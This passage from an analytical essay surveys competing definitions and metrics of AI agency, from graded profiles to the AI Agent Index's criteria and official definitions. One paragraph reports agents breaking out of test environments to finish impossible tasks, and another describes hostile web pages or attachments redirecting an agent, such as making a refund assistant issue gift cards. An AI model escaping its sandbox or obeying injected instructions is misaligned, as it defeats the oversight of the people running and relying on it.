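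| Autonomy | A trading program that halts when its data look wrong | An inspection drone that changes procedure when a sensor fails | A factory controller that devises a response to an unprecedented breakdown |

Temporal coherence, the ability to operate consistently over time by maintaining and updating memory, is Bent's own addition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found the term only in her paper, though other researchers discuss memory under different names.

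Bent isn't quite consistent about learning. She doesn't include it in her minimum requirements, and she profiles as an agent a robot vacuum cleaner that can't improve with experience. Yet she excludes static expert systems, which apply a fixed set of rules, partly because they don't learn. By her stated requirements, she should exclude them only if they change nothing, pursue no goal or keep no record of their surroundings.

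### A profile of one coding agent

Bent's descriptions fit a coding agent fairly well, though she doesn't profile one. Such an agent might work only with text, edit files and run commands in a programmer's project, and keep a file of notes that it reads at the start of each session. It would meet the minimum requirements because its edits last, it plans and revises a series of steps to fix a bug, and its notes preserve its understanding of the project between sessions.

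| Dimension | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Intermediate to advanced | It writes new scripts for unfamiliar problems, but takes in only text. |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Intermediate | It fixes one fault while trying not to cause others, but the programmer sets the aim. |
| Temporal coherence | Intermediate | Its notes preserve decisions and preferences between sessions. |
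| Learning and adaptation | Threshold | Its weights are frozen, so it improves only through its notes. |
| Autonomy | Intermediate | It diagnoses errors and tries other approaches, but asks before risky commands. |

The coding agent's learning level is the most debatable. Bent puts a personal assistant at the threshold because it updates its record of the user's preferences. The characters of Smallville, a virtual town, run on language models and also learn mainly by accumulating memories, but she puts them at the intermediate level. A tester could therefore defend either level for the coding agent.

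Deleting the notes file would lower two of the levels, because the agent would remember nothing beyond the current session and would have no means of improving. It might even fail the minimum requirement of state awareness, unless the tester counted the project's own files as its memory.

### Metrics for each dimension

Bent describes her profiles as purely illustrative and asks for quantitative measures. Lassiter and Bent have since collected such measures in the Agent Compendium, a public online catalogue organised by the five dimensions.

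Environmental interaction has the most varied metrics, covering tool calls, navigation, consistency and robustness. A standard navigation score is zero for a failed trip. For a successful trip, it is the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route the agent took. A robot that travels 15 metres to a kitchen 10 metres away scores 10/15, or about 0.67. To measure robustness to faults, a tester makes some tools time out and divides the agent's success rate with those faults by its normal success rate. A coding agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

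For goal-directed behaviour, the catalogue includes the share of tasks completed and a test that grades purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence from 0 to 4. For autonomy, it has four scales, including the one based on the user's role, and a count of how often a supervisor has to step in.

Most of the survey's many learning metrics measure something other than learning. One is the loop rate, the share of an agent's actions that repeat earlier ones. If a coding agent takes 20 actions and only 15 are distinct, its loop rate is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. Others measure cost, reliability and how well an agent's confidence matches its success. None of the formulas in this part of the survey compares an agent's performance before and after it gains experience. The closest one, which subtracts an agent's score without examples from its score with a few, appears under goal-directed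 behaviour.

Temporal coherence has the weakest coverage. All its formulas come from a single 2026 proposal, which represents a system's internal state as a list of numbers and tracks how far it drifts from a reference state. Outsiders can't do this without access to the model's internals. Lassiter and Bent call for benchmarks of state awareness and memory. Part of the gap comes from how they sorted the material, though, because they list a measure of memory under learning. It counts how many of the steps that depend on earlier information use that information correctly.

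They also found no published method for tracking spatial errors, such as descriptions of impossible layouts, across agents. They note that navigation tests mostly differ from model to model, and that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality levels depend on whether an agent has "mastered" a task but include no criterion for mastery.

### Where to draw a line

A profile avoids a false yes or no, but the yes-or-no question still comes up in practice, because a law has to specify which systems it covers and a benchmark has to specify which ones may enter. Bent answers that question with her minimum requirements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something with no goal, or no influence on its environment, is not an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) looks for the characteristics from Chan and colleagues "to some significant degree". Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability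 Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, plot ChatGPT on a chart of four graded dimensions, but also state that ChatGPT alone is not agentic.

This doesn't refute the graded view, since a law can set a limit on something that varies by degree, as drink-driving laws do with blood alcohol. But police have an instrument for measuring blood alcohol, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that researchers still have to develop and validate metrics for each of their dimensions. Until those metrics exist, two careful assessors could put the same system on different sides of a legal limit.

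Proponents can also reply that a law needs no single cutoff for agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest matching each safeguard to the dimension that makes it necessary. A system with little autonomy might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. A system that acts in the physical world would need an assessment of the harm it could do, whatever its autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* similarly adopts the five user roles and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Regulators would still have to justify each cutoff, but a mistake about one safeguard does less damage than one about whether the law applies at all.

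### Overlapping dimensions

The coding agent's notes file raised its levels of both temporal coherence and learning, so adding up the levels would count one improvement twice. The compendium has the same problem because it lists a measure of computing cost per completed task, with the same formula, under both learning and goal-directed behaviour. Chan and colleagues left autonomy off their list partly because it overlaps with all four of their characteristics.

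Bent accepts that the dimensions affect one another. For instance, a system with a better memory can model its environment better, and one that handles its environment better can work alone for longer. But she argues that the dimensions are still distinct, because learning improves future performance, while autonomy is about coping with a problem now.

Some real systems support her view. The robot vacuum cleaner has intermediate autonomy but doesn't learn. Chan and colleagues mention factory robots that work for long periods without an operator but have no agency in their sense, because they affect only the product in front of them. Overlap is a good reason not to add the levels together, but they are still worth reporting separately, just as doctors record both height and weight even though the two are related.

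### One agent, two sets of permissions

A programmer can make the coding agent ask before every edit, or let it work overnight and read the log in the morning. The model and tools are the same in both cases, but the agent has much more autonomy in the second. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that varied autonomy in this way. An agent wrote messages for participants. In one condition it needed their approval to send anything, in another it sent everything automatically, and in a third it left only critical decisions to them.

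Bent's autonomy dimension mixes permission with ability, since it covers both working without guidance and recovering from errors. Requiring approval for every edit reduces an agent's independence but not its skill at diagnosing faults, so a single autonomy level can't describe both.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil solve this with two scales, one for capability and one for permission. They compare agents to employees who can do a task alone but still need approval for it. An assessor first rates what the agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its permissions, and then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. Advanced coding agents have a capability level of 4 out of 5, so the company could let one pursue a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving its steps. It could also restrict the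 agent to level 3, where each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other protection against harm.

The acceptable level depends on the actions available. A programmer can undo a code change in a system that stores every version, but nobody can simply undo a command to a chemical plant. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that approval doesn't make an action reversible. Requiring a person to approve a payment limits the agent's autonomy, but whether anyone can get the money back still depends on the payment.

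The upper limit seems too strict for simple devices. Zheng and colleagues allow systems with the lowest capability to act only when a person calls on them. A thermostat would presumably belong in this group, but it can safely run for years without anyone starting each cycle. Feng and colleagues handle this case better because they allow a system with modest abilities high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task.

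Other proponents reply that a profile describes a deployment, so it should change when the permissions do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the coding agent access to a customer database, the certificate would lapse until the outside body reviewed the agent again.

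But a certificate can't guarantee that people use their control. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes. They conclude that a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to earn money poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn it by itself.

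## The view that tool-using models are not yet agents

*In the AI industry, 'agentic' takes on a life of its own* (Kaur, 2026) points out that "agency" can mean either one's own power to act or acting on someone else's behalf, and that these meanings are nearly opposite. In baseball, for example, a free agent can sign with any team that will have him, while a player's agent has to negotiate for whatever the player wants. The refund assistant clearly has the second kind of agency. Some researchers hold that a real agent needs the first kind too, so a system that only coordinates tools for another's goal is not an agent, however well it coordinates them.

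### Five structures that should be internal

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, start from Descartes, who grounded agency in independent thought. They examine AI agents on five dimensions (goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning) and argue that a genuine agent contains the structures for all five, instead of getting them from a harness. Deng's post announcing the paper describes the aim as "models that can harness themselves". In the paper, a system is "agentic" if its competence comes from engineered workflows and "agentive" if its abilities arise from within.

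To meet the goal requirement, an agent would have to hold broad goals and break them into smaller ones. The refund assistant does a little of this when it decides to look up the order before the payments. But its broad goal of serving the shop's customers is set by a few sentences in its instructions, and the same model would write poetry if instructed to. An agent given its goal this way can also undergo what *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls goal drift, in which it comes to satisfy local conditions instead of the overall task. The paper proposes one control loop to keep the goal steady and another to revise it when the task has really changed. If a programmer built those loops into the harness, Xing and colleagues would presumably credit the programmer for keeping the goal steady.

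Identity means a picture of oneself that develops with experience. In MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos*, Xing complains that language models have no definition of self, which for him includes knowing one's own limitations and dividing up work accordingly. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a set of criteria for evaluating agents, calls the self-model of current systems "fragmentary". Many agents instead have a set of files. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a community-built agent system that loads the agent's character from SOUL.md and its public face from IDENTITY.md, and keeps a compressed memory in MEMORY.md. Any language model can run on these files, so the owner could replace the model and keep the "identity", or rewrite the identity in a text editor.

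For decision-making, Xing and colleagues want an agent to predict where its possible actions would lead, using a separately trained model of the world, before it picks one. For self-regulation, they want it to learn when such planning is worth the effort. All three had already helped to build much of this. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, split each choice of action into three stages:

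P(*a* | *s*) = Σ P(*u* | *s*) · P(*c* | *s*, *u*) · P(*a* | *s*, *c*)

Here *s* is what the agent believes about its situation, *u* is the decision whether to plan, *c* is the plan with its predicted results, and *a* is the action. The sum runs over all possible *u* and *c*. A learned component called the configurator chooses *u*. In the refund example, the configurator might skip planning for the order lookup but call for a plan before the refund. That plan would predict that one $40 charge will remain after the refund.

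They first ran these stages as separately prompted models, recorded the results, and trained a single model with 8 billion parameters to produce the same kinds of decisions and plans in its own reasoning. In effect, this moved part of a harness into the model. A later version with 30 billion parameters used between 25.8% and 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than competitive models of similar size. Reinforcement learning made its plans reach 22.8% further ahead, while the share of turns with planning rose by only 2.0 percentage points. A model can therefore learn to regulate its own planning, but two of the other requirements remain unmet, because the language model also serves as the model of the world and someone else supplies every goal as a question.

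The learning requirement is the furthest from current practice. Xing and colleagues, quoted in Downes (2026), ask for continuous learning, in which the agent updates its parameters from experience in use and trains on hypothetical runs it generates itself. The refund assistant's weights are frozen, so it will handle its thousandth duplicate charge better than its first only if someone has retrained the model or added to its notes.

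### Organisms and their own standards

Philosophers tend to model agency on human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that this makes simpler forms of agency hard to describe in positive terms. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts instead with simple cells, and defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

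A bacterium swimming towards sugar can illustrate the three conditions in their definition. Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings, as the bacterium does by building and repairing its own membrane. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be a source of activity. The bacterium spends energy to change direction, whereas a grain of sand would only drift. Normativity requires the system to regulate this activity by its own norms. Swimming away from food is a mistake by the bacterium's own standard, because it will starve if it keeps doing so.

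The refund assistant does badly on all three. Engineers decide its boundaries, and a customer's message starts it. If it refunds the wrong card, the shop loses $40 and nothing happens to the assistant. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same criticism of systems that pursue preset goals. An organism distinguishes what supports its survival from what threatens it, while these systems only measure their distance from a target somebody else chose.

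Tomczyk observes in *I Act Therefore I Live* that none of the three conditions mentions being alive, so a machine could in principle meet them. Testing whether one does is harder. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) report that McGregor criticised the definition in 2016 as difficult to express mathematically, and argued that it would be better to interpret systems from outside, using Dennett's intentional stance. They reply that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that starts an action. They also rank agency in four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions. This ranking helps locate the dispute, since the measures of goal-directedness mostly concern the first level, while Barandiaran and colleagues require norms that come from the system itself.

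However, it is odd to require self-maintenance for agency. A firefighter who knowingly dies to save a child is clearly acting. Under a definition that requires self-maintenance, an AI system would also come closer to being an agent the more it worked to keep itself running. That is a reason for caution about building such a system, but a poor reason to say that today's assistants don't act. Biologists also disagree about the concept of agency. Svensson (2026), in *Agency in evolutionary biology*, calls it redundant in that field, so it may be unwise to treat the biological meaning as settled and to assume that AI researchers have strayed from it.

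### Goal, policy generator, memory and environment

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, requires much less of an agent. His working definition gives an agent four parts, (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*). *G* specifies the goal, and may be incomplete and may change. Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system runs. *M* is memory that persists across interactions and affects later behaviour. *E* is the interface to the environment, made up of the available actions and the observations they return.

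A stateless language model fails this test because it has no *M* and doesn't pursue a goal from one interaction to the next. Foster also excludes a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a set condition by applying known corrections. It can run for years without supervision, but it follows a policy its developers wrote in advance. He places systems on a continuum from fixed procedures through planning programs to open-ended generators. A classical planner works out its actions at run time, but engineers must first give it a complete model of what each action does. An agent in Foster's sense has to discover, while acting, what a tool will do and whether the result can be undone.

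A person can supply *G*, so Foster's definition admits a system that pursues users' aims, chooses its own actions, adapts to feedback and remembers earlier conversations. The refund assistant lacks only memory, since its history lasts for a single conversation and Foster distinguishes such working state from memory. A note that the shop charged this customer twice in March would be enough to supply it. It seems strange that one line of text could turn a non-agent into an agent, though any definition that requires memory will have some such threshold.

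### Where a goal comes from

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. It applies this test to OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 to complete their assigned tasks. About 30% to 40% of the testing tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The article argues that agents with goals of their own would have questioned these tasks and probably refused them, but the OpenAI agents went to extraordinary lengths for goals that made no sense.

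A minority of the agents refused to take part and described the plan as unethical. The article attributes these refusals to chance because the same models refused in some runs and joined in during others. But if refusal is the test, inconsistency alone is not a reason to discount them, since people also refuse on some days and give in on others. Inconsistency is some evidence against a settled value, but how strong depends on how often the refusals recur and under what conditions.

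The obvious reply to this argument is that competently pursuing a goal is enough for agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) locates agency in behaviour that a system selects, constrains and revises in relation to an aim, and counts waiting or asking for clarification as highly agentic if it serves that aim. Under the causal definition, it doesn't matter who supplied the goal either. This seems right for judging danger, since a break-in does the same damage whoever wanted the result. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) similarly defines deceit so that it can serve an objective that came from outside. However, he adds that someone who reads out a misleading script on instruction may deceive the listener without having devised the deception.

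Requiring a system to "originate" a goal is also too strict if it means that nothing outside the system put the goal there. People get their goals from evolution, parents and advertising. *Autoreflection* notes a long tradition in developmental psychology that holds that even the human "I" comes from outside, because adults name children and hold them accountable as selves before the children have become selves. Xing and colleagues' request for structures that a system has *internalised* is more defensible, since a system can internalise what others gave it.

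In that form, the requirement has practical consequences. A goal that exists only in the prompt is lost when the prompt is removed, while one trained into the weights may survive a change of instructions. Prompt goals are also easy to hijack. Foster points out that an agent interprets web pages with the same mechanism it uses for its principal's instructions, so a hostile page may redirect it. If a customer's attachment can make a refund assistant issue gift cards instead, the assistant holds its goal weakly and therefore pursues it less well.

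### Whether files belong to the agent

Someone who defines the agent as the whole system can answer that the prompt and memory files are already internal. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, defines an agent as *A* = (*θ*, Σ), where *θ* is the model's parameters and Σ contains the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. On this definition, SOUL.md is as much a part of the agent as the weights are. The forum post *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* also says the components of agency need not all be in one subsystem, though it adds that parts that developed together are likely to work better than arbitrary combinations.

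Deng and colleagues' training method supports this reply. Their prompted models and the 8-billion-parameter model that learned from them both decide when to plan. If they made the same decisions, it would be hard to explain why only the 8-billion-parameter model regulated itself. Moving the configurator inside the model made the system cheaper and easier to train as a unit. Those are good engineering reasons, but they don't obviously bear on agency.

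The reply works well for memory, since a woman who keeps all her appointments in a diary still has plans for Thursday. It works less well for goals, because the rest of the system may have no values that favor one goal over another. If the shop's owner replaced "help customers get the refunds they are owed" with "talk customers out of refunds", an employee would notice that the new instruction conflicted with things she cares about. A system whose only values were in the goal file would have no other values for the new instruction to conflict with. Some current models might well object, which would be evidence that training had given them values of their own.

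### Employees who carry out instructions

A shop assistant who issues refunds according to the shop's rules is also pursuing somebody else's goal. Social Europe treats her ability to refuse as the deciding factor. If she obeys an absurd order, she has to overcome her own judgement or discomfort, and this is why we hold her responsible. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) gives a more exact account, drawn from earlier work by Conte and Castelfranchi, in which an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will serve other goals it already has. The assistant adopts the shop's goal because she wants her wages, or because she likes helping people.

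So the standard doesn't exclude employees, but it could still separate an employee from a model that issued identical refunds, because of what each would do in other circumstances. That difference doesn't matter for checking whether the customer got her $40. It matters more for responsibility, and one reason Social Europe gives for denying that AI systems have agency is that their makers might otherwise escape blame. This is a weak argument, because unwelcome consequences don't make a description false. Calling AI systems agents also needn't shift the blame, since employers are often liable for what their employees do even though the employees are agents.

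### Testing for goals that persist

An evaluation built on this view would mainly test what remains when the tester changes everything around the model, with little attention to whether the agent finishes its task. The tester could run two models on the same set of OpenClaw files, and then one model on two sets of files. If the behaviour changed with the files, the goals would be in the harness, and if it changed with the model, they would be in the weights. The tester could also state a goal in one session, delete every note of it, and look for any effect in a later session. To test for learning, the tester would compare performance before and after a month of use, with the notes deleted. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) calls for roughly this kind of measurement to establish how far such systems meet the criteria for agency.

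Asking the model about its goals is a poor substitute. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model has to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". If the software always takes the model's top-scoring token until the model is asked for the number, and samples at random only for the answer, every run is in the same state up to that question. The answers can still differ, so the model can't have settled on a different number in each run beforehand. Likewise, a model that explains on Friday what it was aiming for on Monday may be coming up with the aim as it answers.

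Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Repeated refusals would be useful evidence of a model's goal, provided the tester varied the wording and the stakes and counted how often the model refused for the same kind of reason.

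Rewarding persistence is risky, though. If a goal survives every change of prompt, its owner can't change it by prompting, but Xing and colleagues want their agentive systems to remain under human oversight. The tests would therefore have to include legitimate corrections as well as stray or hostile instructions, and credit only systems that accept the corrections and resist the hostile instructions. That requires deciding who may create or modify an agent's goals, which Foster leaves open.

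## Which systems count under each definition

All five definitions agree on only one of the seven test systems, the fixed workflow. The table below uses the January 2026 wording of the Theory of Agent and the causal version of goal pursuit. It lists Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels in the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that a definition's proponents gave for that system or a close relative, such as AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

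| System | Runs tools in a loop | Coordinates tools | Adapts if its effects change | By degree | Has its own goals and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: no model | No: nothing to coordinate | Alone, no†; with its designers, yes† | Very low: one simple task | No: the goal is the designer's |
| Game-playing policy, frozen | No: no tool calls | No: it can't choose to think longer | Alone, no†; with its training, yes† | Low: 3, 1, 2, 1† | No: it has stopped learning |
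| Chatbot without tools | No: it doesn't control any steps† | Unclear: internal tools only | Unclear: frozen weights, but it can read about a change | Low to middling: 2, 2, 3, 3† | No: no memory† |
| Search-only chatbot | Yes: it decides when to search | Yes: it can reason or search | Unclear, for the same reason | Slightly above the plain chatbot | No: no lasting goal |
| Retrieve-then-answer workflow | No: code fixes the steps† | No: code fixes the steps | No: its steps never adapt | Low: little autonomy | No: engineers built the structure† |
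| Coding agent with a terminal | Yes† | Yes | Probably, if its policy includes what it has read | Fairly high: 3, 3, 4, 3† | Disputed |
| Model directing other models | Yes for OpenAI†, no for Anthropic† | Yes: models count as tools† | Probably, but as one agent or several | Depends on what the other models can do | Disputed |

The last column combines two standards. In *Critique of the Agent Model*, Xing and colleagues call genuine agents "agentive", and none of the seven systems clearly qualifies. Foster's standard is easier to meet, and the coding agent would meet it if it kept notes between sessions.

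Even the agreement about workflows is of limited use. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank's innovation laboratory compared ten agent platforms. Most of the company systems that Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid observed were workflows in which a model directed some of the steps, so they don't fit neatly into any row.

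### The chatbot that only searches

A search-only chatbot counts as an agent under the 2025 wording of the Theory of Agent because it runs tools in a loop and coordinates them to acquire knowledge. The bank's own definition would exclude it. According to Ali and colleagues, the bank defines agentic AI as systems that work towards a goal for someone by planning and carrying out actions that call other systems and change their state, and a search-only chatbot changes nothing. The requirement to change state separates agents from conversational assistants. The bank worries most about these changes, because a wrong action can spread into records and later decisions.

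*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test. It examines 22 systems that were publicly available and interactive, worked in several steps, and called tools or took actions. A chatbot that searches twice before it answers could qualify. The looser test suits a study of how user interfaces could help govern agents, since people may want to see what a search assistant is doing and interrupt it, even if it can't change anything.

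### The thermostat and its maker

None of the five definitions clearly counts a thermostat on its own as an agent, but Poole and Mackworth do in their textbook. They write in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of the third edition on artint.info, that a thermostat has built-in preferences, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, although it arguably doesn't know that it has them. Their agents range from the thermostat to "society itself" and include an advisory system that relies on people to observe and act for it. A chatbot without tools would fit that description.

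Kenton and colleagues attribute the thermostat's purpose to the device and its designers together. Poole and Mackworth accept that an agent's preferences often come from its designer, so the two sides hardly disagree about the facts. A textbook on building agents can reasonably treat preferences as something an engineer puts into a device. But finding out whether a device will pursue its goal in new conditions requires the causal test, which the thermostat fails.

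### One agent with tools, or several agents

Suppose one model directs three helper models to handle a refund. One helper finds the order, one checks the payments and one reads the policy, and then the director issues the refund. This system could count as one agent with three tools or as four agents. OpenAI calls the arrangement a manager that uses other agents as tools, which fits both descriptions. *AgentOrchestra* treats agents, tools and environments as separate components, but the builder still has to decide which category a helper belongs to.

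An example from Kenton and colleagues shows that two different counts of the agents in a system can both be right. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions using a critic's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The actor's only goal is to follow the estimates, while the critic's goal is to make them match the real reward, so the causal procedure finds two agents. A coarser but also accurate model of the same system has one agent that acts to influence its surroundings and its reward.

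The error comes from a third diagram, which shows the critic as an agent and the actor as machinery. In that diagram, the system doesn't seem to be trying to influence its surroundings, although it is. An analyst could make the same mistake with the director's helpers. If each helper pursues its own goal, the analyst should model either all four as agents or the whole team as one agent. If all four share one goal, the procedure merges them into a single agent, a flaw that Kenton and colleagues hope to fix.

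The answer also affects how far the director should trust a helper. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) distinguishes tools that observe the world, such as sensors and database queries, from tools that generate propositions, such as models consulted as experts. Common frameworks for building agents treat the output of both as observations. Suppose the payments helper reports that the shop charged the customer twice. The report rests on evidence if the helper looked up the payments and is a guess if it didn't, but the director receives the same sentence either way. If all the tools are models with no access to anything else, none of the reports the director receives have been checked against evidence.

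For most purposes, it seems best to call a helper a tool if it only returns text, and an agent if it can make calls of its own. If the helper is an agent, somebody has to find out what it saw and what it changed, and the director's record may not show either.

### How the 2025 AI Agent Index chose its systems

Staufer, Feng and colleagues had to decide which real products count as agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026. The index records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 systems as it stood on 31 December 2025. To be included, a system must meet all four criteria, which are taken from earlier graded accounts, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. The index does not choose among the definitions of an agent.

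| Agency criterion | What the system must do | Working test |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user | At least level 2 of 5 on the scale named after the user's role |
| Goal complexity | Pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into parts | At least three autonomous tool calls, reliably, without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Change its surroundings substantially and directly | Write access to a computer, and a choice of tools |
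| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks | No numerical test |

The refund assistant would probably meet the second and third criteria, because it makes four tool calls and the last one changes the shop's accounts. A search-only chatbot fails the third criterion however many searches it makes. Staufer and colleagues distinguish the web search features of ChatGPT and Claude from browser agents because the search features mainly retrieve and summarise information. The index still includes ChatGPT and Claude, presumably because of their other tools.

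The autonomy test is somewhat ambiguous, even though it sets a numbered level. Staufer and colleagues borrow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording for intermediate autonomy, in which a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. They equate this with level 2 of the user-role scale, where the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together. But an agent that turns to a person only for critical decisions sounds more like level 4, where the user is an approver. Applying the borrowed wording strictly could therefore exclude some systems that pass at level 2.

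### Exclusions that have nothing to do with agency

Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for agents, found 95 candidates, and kept 30. Some of the other 65 may also be agents, because agency was only one of three groups of criteria.

The second group of criteria concerns impact, and a system needs to meet only one of them. It can have at least 10,000 searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that is worth at least $1 billion or appears on one of several industry and transparency lists. A little-known product from a small company could meet none of these criteria and still be as much of an agent as the systems in the index.

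The third group concerns practicality, and a system must meet all three of its criteria: it must be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and able to do general tasks. These criteria exclude agents that companies use only internally, frameworks for building agents, and specialised agents for law or programming. The index includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it can do general tasks by writing code, but excludes GitHub Copilot, which Staufer and colleagues classify as a narrow coding agent. The coding agent among the seven test systems could therefore meet every agency criterion and still be excluded for serving only programmers.

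The 13 business platforms in the index raise the opposite problem. Staufer and colleagues describe them as typically workflow builders with agentic actions in some steps, and assess the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. That is a sensible way to document what a platform can do, but if Ali and colleagues' observations are typical, many customers will have built something closer to a workflow.

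### The looser first edition

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, covered 67 systems as of the end of 2024. Its agency test used the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues but set no minimum number of tool calls. A system had to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web and summarise the results. A search-only chatbot failed in both years, but in 2024 it failed because its agency did not meaningfully exceed ChatGPT-4o's.

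In other respects the first edition was more inclusive. It accepted specialised agents and academic projects, the latter making up 18 of the 67 systems. Fifty systems, or 75%, worked mainly in software engineering or computer use. It excluded language models as such, but made discretionary exceptions for a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, including OpenAI's o3.

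The refund assistant would probably have been left out of both editions. The first edition reports that many customer-service systems didn't meet its criteria, and names several with no meaningfully greater agency than ChatGPT-4o. The assistant would fail the second edition's criteria because it serves one shop and can't do general tasks. IBM's watsonx was too much like ChatGPT-4o for the first edition but appears in the second. A change in either the product or the criteria could explain this.

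### What the criteria do to the safety findings

Both editions found that developers publish little about safety. The figures are harder to compare than they look.

| Publicly documented | First edition, 67 systems | Second edition, 30 systems |
|---|---|---|
| A safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

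Some of the apparent rapid progress in the first row may come from how systems were selected, because the second edition excluded small academic projects and favoured large companies, which are more likely to have a safety policy. Even if none of the 18 academic projects in the first edition had a policy, the share among the other 49 systems would have been 13/49, or 27%, so excluding those projects can't explain the whole rise to 50%. The rest could reflect a real improvement, the selection of larger companies, or a difference in what the two editions counted as a policy.

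The second edition's main finding also depends on which systems the edition includes. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. If a stricter definition classed the 13 business platforms as workflows and excluded them, the overall share would fall to 66 of 136 entries, or 49%. Adding systems from small developers might raise it, since the most thorough reports came from large AI companies.

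Staufer and colleagues report one such effect. When they asked companies to check their entries, 23% responded, compared with 36% for the first edition. They attribute the drop to the first edition's inclusion of academic groups, which responded more often. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers became less cooperative.

In both years, developers said more about what their systems could do than about how they had tested them for safety, and this finding seems less dependent on the selection criteria. In the second edition, only four of the 30 systems had a safety document written for the agent itself and not just for the underlying model. Different criteria would change that number, but only an unusual selection would make it a majority.

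### Official definitions

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven official, academic and corporate descriptions of agentic AI and reports that no major treaty, statute or regulation contains a widely adopted, binding definition. Official bodies have described it in guidance and reports, but their descriptions conflict.

| Body and document | Does it define agents? | What it covers |
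|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | No | AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy" |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, technology guidance | Yes, not binding | Agentic AI as a system that coordinates several agents |
| European Commission, report on agentic AI (2025) | Yes, not binding | A multi-agent system in which each agent does a subtask |
| OECD, recommendation on AI | No | AI systems that differ in autonomy and adaptiveness |
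| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | No | AI systems, from fully autonomous to fully manual |
| Singapore, Model AI Governance Framework (2020) | No | AI in general, with a category for decisions carried out without human oversight |
| New Zealand, guidance for businesses (2025) | Yes, not binding | A system that designs its own workflow and uses tools for someone |

The survey understates what US standards bodies have done because it omits NIST's January 2026 inquiry, which describes agent systems. Its Singapore entry is a 2020 framework that predates agents built on language models, so it gives little indication of how Singapore would treat one now.

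By these descriptions, both EU bodies would count a model that directs other models as agentic AI, but not a coding agent working alone. The Data Protection Supervisor would call the coding agent an "AI agent", which it treats as something simpler. New Zealand's wording covers both systems. Osmond and Jego object that the number of models is the wrong criterion. One model in a loop with write access to a live database can do much more damage than a group of models that only exchange messages. This seems right, and it matches the earlier point that the calls helpers make matter more than the number of helpers.

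### The gap below a high threshold

Osmond and Jego also warn that if regulators defined agentic AI as systems at level 4 or 5 of autonomy, they would create a "*de facto* safe harbour" at level 3, where a single model plans and carries out several steps without lasting memory. A level 3 system already has tools and a loop, which in their view are the source of the risk, but its developer would escape any duty that applied only to agents.

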